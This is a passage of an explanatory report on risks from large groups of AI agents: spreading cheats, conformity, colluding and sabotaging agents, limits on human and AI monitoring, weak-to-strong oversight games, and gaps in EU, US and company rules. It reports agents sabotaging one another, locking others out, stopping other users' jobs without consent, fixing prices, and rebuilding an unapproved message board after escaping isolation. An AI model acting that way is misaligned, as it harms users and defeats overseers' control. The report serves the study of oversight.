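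Harmful ideas unrelated to the task seem to spread less easily. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether one agent could convert its teammates to a cause while they worked on a coding project. Enthusiasm for whale conservation spread more readily than the belief that AI should dominate humans, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. They call the risk "real but currently limited". Vaid's cheats may have spread further because they helped agents pass their test. The agents that joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were also sharing methods for their own tasks.

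### Conformity

Agents may also adopt an opinion because most of the group holds it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed agents the group's current opinions and asked which of two they supported. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, this formula fitted the answers well:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

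P is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1, when every agent supports the second opinion, to +1, when every agent supports the first. h is the model's own preference, and β is its tendency to conform. tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1.

Suppose h = 0.1 and β = 2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, and the group drifts towards near-unanimous support for it. But if 96.5% of the group already supports the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 3.5% of the time, so that majority persists. The same agents can therefore settle on either opinion, depending on where the group starts. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, a group could get stuck on the less favoured opinion in this way for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT.

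In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents in a group. Pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word from two options, and the group gradually settled on one. Small groups could settle on either word, but above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same one. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, agents preferred one word when alone, but groups of six or more favoured the other, so a test with five agents would have wrongly predicted what larger groups favoured.

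Group behavior can still be predictable. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had groups of 12 agents decide whether to dismiss security alerts. An agent working alone dismissed two of the alerts at similar rates, 39% and 34%, but in a group the rates differed by 28 percentage points. By watching such groups in normal operation, the researchers predicted to within 5 points how groups of up to 48 would respond to planted agents that always voted to dismiss. When an explicit rule governed the decision, tests of a single agent also predicted the group well, at least until the planted agents added persuasive arguments. The study used one small model and rewarded agents for agreeing, so real groups may conform less.

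### One agent for each user

Agents in an open network serve different people, so decisions that are sensible for each user can add up to a poor result for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's appointment calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code.

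On average, teams did worse than a coordinator in all four settings, even when the agents could message one another. With the shared budget, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and a team achieved 30%. In the merging queue, the figures were 92% and 81%. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request, such as eating early because of medication, about twice as often as a team did.

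In the budget teams, a smaller share of agents acted when the team was larger. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents ever acted in teams of four (about 2.6 agents), compared with 10% in teams of 16 (about 1.6). With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% (about 3.3 agents) to 25% (about 4). The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason. Some agents also interfered with one another. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

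Simple changes often helped, though different settings needed different ones. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For orders and bookings, a software check made agents read their messages before paying. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, agents honoured the request 73% of the time with this check and 46% without it. A company can add such controls to its own systems, but an open network may have no one with the authority to impose them.

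### Conflict and collusion

Anthropic tested what happens when agents receive incompatible tasks. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

How the conflicts ended depended on the model. Over 120 four-hour runs per model, the agents reached a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many successful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Some Mythos 5 runs still involved harm before the truce, when one agent locked the others out and later reversed this.

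The agents sometimes made decisions that were their users' to make. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their original instructions. This ended the conflict peacefully, but a supervisor who saw only that the agents were cooperating could miss that two users did not get what they asked for.

Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Anthropic placed three to eight agents with the same costs in a simulated market, where each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Monitoring messages would therefore not be enough to detect this kind of collusion.

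### Identical choices

Copies of one model can also act together without intending to. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. That was harmless, but in another Anthropic experiment, agents competing to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity all sent requests as fast as they could. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

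Agents may even leave a resource idle because they all avoid it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning kept avoiding the emptier road, which left the whole group worse off. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found a similar loss in groups of nine agents with five different models. Giving each agent a different random number, instead of the same one, reduced the loss. Operators can therefore sometimes break up identical behaviour with little effort and without changing the model.

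Tests of a single agent cannot reveal this risk. Suppose a model makes a dangerous decision in 1% of situations. If 1,000 copies faced the same situation and erred independently, about ten would make that decision, and the other 990 might notice. If all the copies chose alike, there would be a 99% chance that none made it and a 1% chance that all did. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the worst outcome is far more serious when the copies choose alike.

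### Which effects should grow with numbers

The case for expecting more cheating in larger groups is clearest when cheating spreads through a shared record, because more agents could start it and more could read about it. Cheating spreads more slowly if each agent sees only a few neighbours' work. An operator could therefore limit sharing, but the group would lose some of the benefit of sharing useful discoveries. A reliable check that removes faulty work before other agents can read it would preserve more of that benefit.

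When an operator adds copies of an agent, identical errors can do more damage, though they do not become more likely. Any pair of agents can come into conflict, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. A company can avoid many of these conflicts by giving its agents compatible tasks, but no one can do this for an open network.

The evidence on diffusion of responsibility is less clear. Shen and colleagues varied the size of their consulting teams from 3 to 16 agents, along with the agents' roles and connections, and found that the ethical gap did not depend strongly on any of these. Activity fell in Paliskara and colleagues' larger teams, which suggests that size can matter when no one is in charge. With a lead, those teams outperformed a coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were 16. One safety lead can test a program with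 eight parts but could not check the work of 10,000 agents without many deputies, and no experiment has tested such a hierarchy.

Collusion does not necessarily increase with the number of agents. Among human sellers, more competitors usually make a price agreement harder to maintain, because more firms could profit by breaking it. Copies of one model may be less likely to break such an agreement, but experiments on markets with three to eight agents are too small to settle the question. Flint and colleagues found that conformity can make large groups easier to predict, though a predictable group may still settle on the wrong choice.

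Small-group tests can reveal some problems, such as confusion over who is responsible, but they are poor at finding rare behaviour that spreads. If one agent in 10,000 would start cheating unprompted, a developer would need to run about 30,000 agents to have a 95% chance that at least one would cheat. A person or another system would then have to find the cheating in the records of all those agents.

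## Measuring how much AI work people can oversee

The Navier–Stokes agents generated 130 billion tokens, or about 97 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 6.5 million hours to read it all, which is 3,250 working years of 2,000 hours each. Each agent wrote more than seven times as fast as a person reads, so keeping up with all 10,000 would have taken about 74,000 readers working around the clock. Even a run a hundredth of that size would take one person 32 working years to read.

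People who supervise large groups of agents therefore need alternatives to reading everything the agents produce. They can read a sample, check only the results, or have software do the checking. They can also slow the agents down or run fewer of them. Each extra agent creates more human work under some of these methods than under others.

### Reading a sample

Random sampling is a cheap way to estimate how often agents break a rule. If they break it in a share θ of their actions, and the supervisor wants an estimate with a standard error of τ, the number of actions to check is

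θ(1 − θ) / τ².

With a true rate of 5% and a standard error of one percentage point, this comes to 475 actions, whether the agents took a hundred thousand actions or ten billion. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when an AI judge can make the audit cheaper. The judge labels many actions, and people label a smaller number to measure its errors. If the judge's labels cost almost nothing, this method saves money only when measuring those errors leaves less uncertainty per human label than θ(1 − θ). If the judge's errors are unpredictable, using it can make the audit more expensive.

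Sampling is much worse at catching rare events. If one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a sample of 475 has less than a 5% chance of including one. If the whole run contains only one such action, the chance of finding it equals the share of the record that people read. A hundred people would read about 3% of the Navier–Stokes record in a year. Doubling the number of agents would halve that share.

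Behaviour that has already spread is easier to catch. If 1% of agents have copied a cheat, a random sample of 300 agents has a 95% chance of including at least one that cheated. But the Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 13 million tokens each, so reading 300 complete records would take nearly 100 working years. Supervisors would have to read only part of each record, and could miss the cheat.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes checking a sample of work to test whether staff understand what they approve. Independent auditors would pick an important experiment or code change and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. The staff would need to thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, but would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which often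 no one in the industry can do. If they failed, work on that project would stop until they could explain it.

A few such audits could reveal that staff have generally lost track of what their agents are doing, but would probably miss an isolated harmful act. The chance of an audit would also give everyone a reason to keep up. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme that makes proof of understanding a condition for continuing development at a leading AI company.

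### Checking only the results

The workload of a supervisor who checks only results grows with how much the agents deliver, not with how much they write along the way. The agents that built Anthropic's C compiler generated 140 million tokens, which would take about 7,000 hours to read. Reviewing the 100,000 lines of the finished program would take 500 hours, at an assumed 200 lines an hour.

Checking only the results doesn't show whether the agents broke rules to reach them, even when the results are correct. It also reduces the work of oversight only if many agents produce few results. If 10,000 agents each manage a different customer's account, they produce results as fast as they act, and a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone checks it.

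### Machine-checked proofs and tests

Proof checkers and test suites can check more results when given more computing power, with no extra human reading. People still have to write or approve the statement that the software checks, so their work grows with the variety of tasks. A thousand agents proving parts of one theorem may need only one statement, but they might need a thousand sets of rules if they were doing different office jobs. An error in a rule affects every result checked against it.

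*FormalJudge* (2026) applies this approach to agents' conduct. A language model extracts simple facts from an agent's record, and a logic program then determines whether those facts amount to deception. The researchers compared this method with ordinary AI judges on 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. The ordinary judges became much less accurate as the agents got larger, and the formal method's lead over them grew. But the language model can get the facts wrong, and the test covered only six types of deception.

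### AI monitors

AI review can grow as fast as the work if the operator pays for enough computing to run a monitor for every agent. The usual limit is the number of alerts that people have to resolve. Suppose 10,000 agents each take one action a minute for 88 hours, and monitors flag 1% of these actions. People then have to resolve 528,000 alerts, which at two minutes each takes 17,600 hours, or nearly nine working years. That is far less than 3,250 years, but resolving the alerts as they arrive would still require 200 people on duty at all times.

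Raising fewer alerts usually means missing more dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measured this trade-off for an AI guard that reviewed 125 actions, some of them ambiguous or adversarial. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to flag nearly all the safe ones too. It would probably do better on routine work, where most actions are clearly harmless.

People may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. In the same study, three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance, labelled the 125 actions. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human experts might agree more or less.

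Adding similar monitors may catch few extra problems because their errors are correlated. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make monitoring frontier models possible are weakening.

### Limits on speed or numbers

An operator can also limit the agents' work to what people can review. A person reading everything an agent writes can keep up with only about 5.6 tokens a second, less than a seventh of the Navier–Stokes agents' pace. With the monitors described above, each person can resolve 30 alerts an hour, so a team of ten could supervise about 500 agents.

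Limits like these keep human review from falling behind, but they remove much of the speed and scale that make large groups valuable. The operator can also lift the limit at any time, by hiring more reviewers or by letting the monitors decide more cases alone. The second option is quicker and cheaper, and it is more tempting when a competitor has already taken it.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

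Software companies have already faced this choice. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) they merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. By the end of the study period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

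| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the total volume gives a rough estimate of how many pull requests people reviewed. The number with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the change, but approved about twice as many without comment.

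The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The reversal rate could also miss faults, because developers reverse a change only when someone notices a fault, and people were examining a smaller share of the code.

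Human review slowed some of the work. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. But review did not set a fixed limit on the company's output, because the company could bypass the reviewers. Output kept rising, and managers could not tell from the number of merged changes that the work was getting less human review.

AI research shows a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, while humans left fewer review comments per line. The number of comments per line was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

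Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm oversight long before AI writes anything experts can't understand. The company's experience fits this view. Its typical pull request grew from 35 lines before the target to only 61 in April 2026, so the difficulty was mainly the number of changes.

### When people hold back the output

In other cases, human work does seem to limit output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of code changes, by 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases to users rose by 30%.

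Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines output from the previous stage with human effort. How easily one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without extra human effort, while a high value means that code can easily make up for a shortage of effort. They estimate σ at 0.25. For a single stage where code (X) and human effort (H) have equal weight, the output is then

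Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code rises 2.8-fold and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If code rose 2.8-fold and human effort doubled, output would rise about 2.3-fold. On this account, once a company has automated programming, it gains most by freeing up more human time to review code and prepare releases.

However, Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from output patterns and do not measure review time. Developers may also have had little new software worth releasing. On four large software marketplaces, the number of new applications grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not.

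A bottleneck can help oversight by giving people a chance to review software before it reaches users, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how much they have to understand. Lines of code rose about 17-fold while releases rose only 1.3-fold, so each release may contain roughly 13 times as much new code. Some of this may be routine and need little review, but a person who approves a release still has far more to check than before.

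Review probably limits output less when an organisation can easily skip it. A company can let software approve a small code change within seconds, but it may find it harder to skip deciding what to release or finding out whether customers want it. Review required only by company policy is therefore a weaker limit on a swarm than a step the work itself depends on.

### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

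If AI systems take over more of the review, people need to know whether weaker systems that they trust can supervise stronger ones that they don't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this with four games between a supervising model and one that tries to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the expected chance that the supervisor wins is

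1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the supervisor's rating at the game and E_H is its opponent's. A player rated 400 points lower should therefore win about one game in 11. The researchers then measured how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, which they took from people's ratings of different models' answers.

The table shows the estimated success of oversight when the system being supervised is 400 points ahead in general ability.

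| Game | The supervisor's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate result is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally falls as the gap in ability grows.

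These estimates already assume that people divide the task in the best way. A trusted model can supervise a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next, up to a much stronger system. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to work. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps can help a great deal in games that favour the supervisor, but that supervising the strongest system directly, in a single step, appears best in games that favour the supervisor's opponent.

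Debate, Mafia and Wargames give some reason for optimism, because skill at supervising rose faster with general ability than skill at defeating supervision did. If those trends continued, a given gap in general ability would matter less as both sides improved. The trend went the other way in Backdoor Code, although this was because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. The games are also much simpler than real supervision, and the models were only role-playing as instructed.

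Engels and colleagues also show how risk accumulates when people have to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI carries a 1% risk of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding failure through 69 generations is about half. Those generations would take almost 35 years at two a year, but less than six years at one a month. Faster progress can therefore bring a likely failure sooner even if no single generation becomes more dangerous.

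### Debate with human and AI judges

Later studies have looked more closely at debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope an answer is easier to judge when a capable critic points out its flaws.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with one AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, did not improve accuracy. When groups of people combined their choices in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

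The results for AI judges were mixed. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy. The human results look better partly because the researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the topic, which gave people more room to improve. Even after a debate, individual people were wrong about 40% of the time.

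*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. In five pairings of models, a stronger model proposed answers to programming problems or visual puzzles and a weaker one judged them. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

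A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so this kind of oversight can require few resources. Longer debates may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF (2026)*, an additional rebuttal helped a weakened judge nearly match the results of a standard judge without one. Neither result shows that debate works for questions whose answers no one can check. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

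The strongest theoretical case for debate comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with s simple logical steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits of the record. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to say which step is in dispute, and the other three bits are that step's result and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit. For 130 billion steps, the judge would need to read about 40 bits, compared with thousands of years of reading for a person who went through 130 billion tokens.

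The theorem assumes that every step follows an exact rule and that the honest debater can always find an error if there is one. Much of what agents do, such as deciding which source to trust, has no exact rule. If both debaters are copies of one model and share a blind spot, both may miss the same mistake. The theorem therefore shows that human work does not have to grow in proportion to AI work, but only for problems that people can specify precisely.

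### Must oversight fall behind?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the gap between what AI can do and what people can check will widen unless society invests heavily in verification. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task. The cost of checking the result falls more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show up. Companies may still profit from using unchecked work if other people bear much of the harm.

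Catalini and colleagues also expect expertise to become scarcer, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to recognise good work, and experts help train their replacements by recording what they know. A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, gives this concern some support. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

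The size of the problem depends on how much human time each piece of AI work needs. If AI labour grows 25-fold in a year and human reviewing time grows 5%, people have about 4% as much time for each piece of work as before. To maintain the same level of review, better tools would have to make each hour of human review about 24 times as productive. That gain is implausible for ordinary reading, but proof checking already comes close to it for some mathematics, because a person can approve a short statement however long the proof is.

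The argument therefore does not show that oversight must fall behind. It applies best where judging quality or conduct takes human time and no one can write exact rules for it. Catalini and colleagues themselves think that better records of what AI systems do, training for human reviewers and legal liability for harm could help verification keep up.

### Can AI labour close the gap?

The opposite view is that AI labour enlarges oversight as fast as it enlarges the work, because an operator who can afford another agent can usually afford another monitor. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review spread to most of the code within months. But a company can add AI reviewers without reducing the number of cases that need a person. The human workload is roughly

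agents × actions per agent × share of actions flagged × time per alert.

Doubling both the agents and the monitors doubles the number of alerts. To keep the human workload constant, the operator must halve either the share of actions flagged or the time people spend on each alert, without missing more problems. Adding monitors of the same quality won't reduce either one on its own.

AI systems can also help build better monitors and tests, which could reduce the work people have to do, unless oversight research reaches diminishing returns too quickly. The experiments with AI judges suggest that a capable critic can help considerably, but that adding more judges often does not help.

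At the company in He and colleagues' study, human oversight fell behind, since the share of changes with a written human comment nearly halved while the volume of changes tripled. Whether oversight as a whole fell behind depends on how well the AI reviewers did their job, which the study did not measure. Counting how often people intervene in agents' work would not answer this either, since, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person may step in because they understand the code or simply because a test failed.

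Under one proposal, a company would gather better evidence by examining the faults it found in its work and recording how serious each was, how long it took to find, and how much human and AI review it had already passed. If serious faults passed AI review more often than human review of similar work, AI would be increasing the amount of checking without fully matching the quality of human review. The comparison would still leave out faults that nobody had found.

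## Whether laws and company safety rules cover pooled systems

A company decides how closely people check its agents' work unless a law or its own published policy sets a minimum. Most current rules on advanced AI apply to individual models. They take effect when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, releases it to the public, or finds a dangerous ability in testing. An operator can make a group of agents much more capable without doing any of these things.

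### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", such as evaluating the models and reducing serious risks. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, puts a model in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This total covers the training of one model, regardless of how many copies the company later runs.

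Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and a developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. If the developer finishes in 100 days, the same cluster can run about 260,000 copies of the model, and the presumption still doesn't apply. Counting the operations used to run the copies would change little. Generating 130 billion tokens, as the Navier–Stokes agents did, would take this model about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, so the developer would need about 77 such runs to pass the threshold.

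The strongest models almost certainly exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the gap matters mainly for groups of smaller or more specialised agents, as in the patchwork AGI hypothesis. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It could perhaps designate a modest model that became dangerous in large numbers, but someone would have to notice the danger first, and the designation would apply to the model and not to the group.

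### Models that never reach the market

The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company first makes a model available in the EU. After the July 2026 amendment, Article 2 still exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company markets a model or puts it into service (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). OpenAI had not released its internal model when 10,000 copies of it worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the run probably triggered none of these duties.

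A company's own use of an AI system can bring the system under the Act, but only if the company uses it in the EU for its intended purpose. The Act also covers systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. A proof that European mathematicians build on might count as output used in the EU, though the Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

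Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. This provision fits the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face poorly, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated and they reached the outside world only when the isolation failed.

A team of agents that one company designs could count as a single AI system, since the EU AI Act defines the term broadly. An open network is harder to cover, because many of the Act's duties fall on a "provider", meaning whoever develops a system and markets it or uses it under their own name, and no one does this for the network as a whole. The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, so a provider that has to plan for such misuse would have to consider how its agent interacts with others. But the duty to plan for it applies mainly to high-risk systems, and according to Orrick's *EU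 AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendment postponed the high-risk duties for many of these to 2027 and 2028.

The EU's AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and its underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This amendment made a swarm built by one company easier to supervise. A swarm built from several companies' models falls outside this arrangement, so several authorities might each see only part of it.

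### Access before release in the United States

US federal policy relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

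Testing agents individually could badly underestimate what a group can do. If a model has a 0.2% chance of breaking into a type of server, a tester who gives it ten tries will probably see only failures, but a group that makes 2,000 independent tries will succeed about 98% of the time. The government could test for this by running large groups itself. But the White House had not published its framework for testing AI models by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and outsiders did not know in October which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). A developer that keeps a model for its own use also has no release date from which to count back 30 days.

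As passed in 2025, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally. However, it defines a frontier model by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Criminal law depends on what someone does, so it can apply to a thousand agents as easily as to one. Under the June order, the Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting computer crimes that involve AI, including the use of agents to access data illegally. This suits cases where a person directs the agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for an espionage campaign in which one agent divided the work into tasks and others carried them out. Anderson notes that Anthropic's monitoring failed because no single task looked harmful. If agents start an attack that nobody asked for, prosecutors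 will find it much harder to show that a person intended it.

### What company frameworks require

A company's own policy can go further than these laws on internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If, between reports, the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy calls for evaluations of each model but not of groups, and it sets no limit on how many agents can work together.

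One of its thresholds could still register the effects of pooling. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The second test measures results, so a gain from 10,000 well-coordinated agents counts as much as a gain from a better model. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. The test would not detect a swarm that worked on something else, such as a mathematical problem or a cyberattack.

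At that threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical work on AI development and have AI systems search them for threats, including threats from other AI systems. It also recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry but will not commit to meeting them alone, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also cover some internal systems. The April version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents used only internally if they substantially advance what the company's AI can do. In September, Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Both versions define danger by ability, and neither caps the number of agents.

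Such policies also depend on what the company monitors. Anderson reports that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for the evaluations that led to the July attack. OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board without noticing it, and the agents later set it up again. Anderson considers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report thoughtful, but thinks it underestimates the danger that many copies of a model will fail in the same way at once.

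### Controlled markets for agents

Calls for rules on groups of agents became more common after the July attack. *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) describes growing concern about agents that act outside their instructions. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) argues that making models safe one at a time is not enough.

The most detailed proposal is the "sandbox economy" in *Distributional AGI Safety*, where agents with different owners would trade in a digital market with a controlled boundary. Agents could get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check their payments, code and messages before these affected the real world. Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would have a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. An agent that broke trust would quickly lose its credentials.

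Before taking on risky work, an agent would also have to post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A bond deters misconduct only if its size, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain. If cheating earns $100 and the overseer catches one case in ten, the bond has to be more than $1,000. Someone with 10,000 agents would then have to tie up more than $10 million.

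The proposal also includes triggers based on direct measurements of the group. Circuit breakers, modelled on the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply, would respond to a sudden rise in transactions between agents, a group taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of new tools. They could slow particular agents or pause all non-essential activity until someone had explained the anomaly. If an agent started creating many others, or success rates on benchmark tasks suddenly rose, the market could quarantine the agents and ration their computing power.

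The market's operator could enforce all this, but only inside the market. Tomašev and colleagues accept that each useful connection to the real world could also let agents escape, and that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check their actions. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careless agents may undercut careful ones. The researchers suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but this works only if customers care enough about safety to pay for it. In July, the agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, so a circuit breaker on only the official channels could have missed those messages.

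Several markets may also operate without a common authority. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Someone harmed by a deal between agents on three platforms might find that none of the three could remedy the harm.

### Who is able to act

An August 2026 report for the Australian government concentrates on this problem of authority. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort groups of agents by how much common governance they have:

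- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, and none of them controls the whole.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority exists.

The report lists who could act on each risk. It covers several dangers that rules on single models leave out, such as agents that hide messages from monitors, oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene, and groups with abilities that no member has and no one approved. A company that wants to connect its agents to a supplier's could use the framework to see which controls it can apply alone and which need the supplier's agreement.

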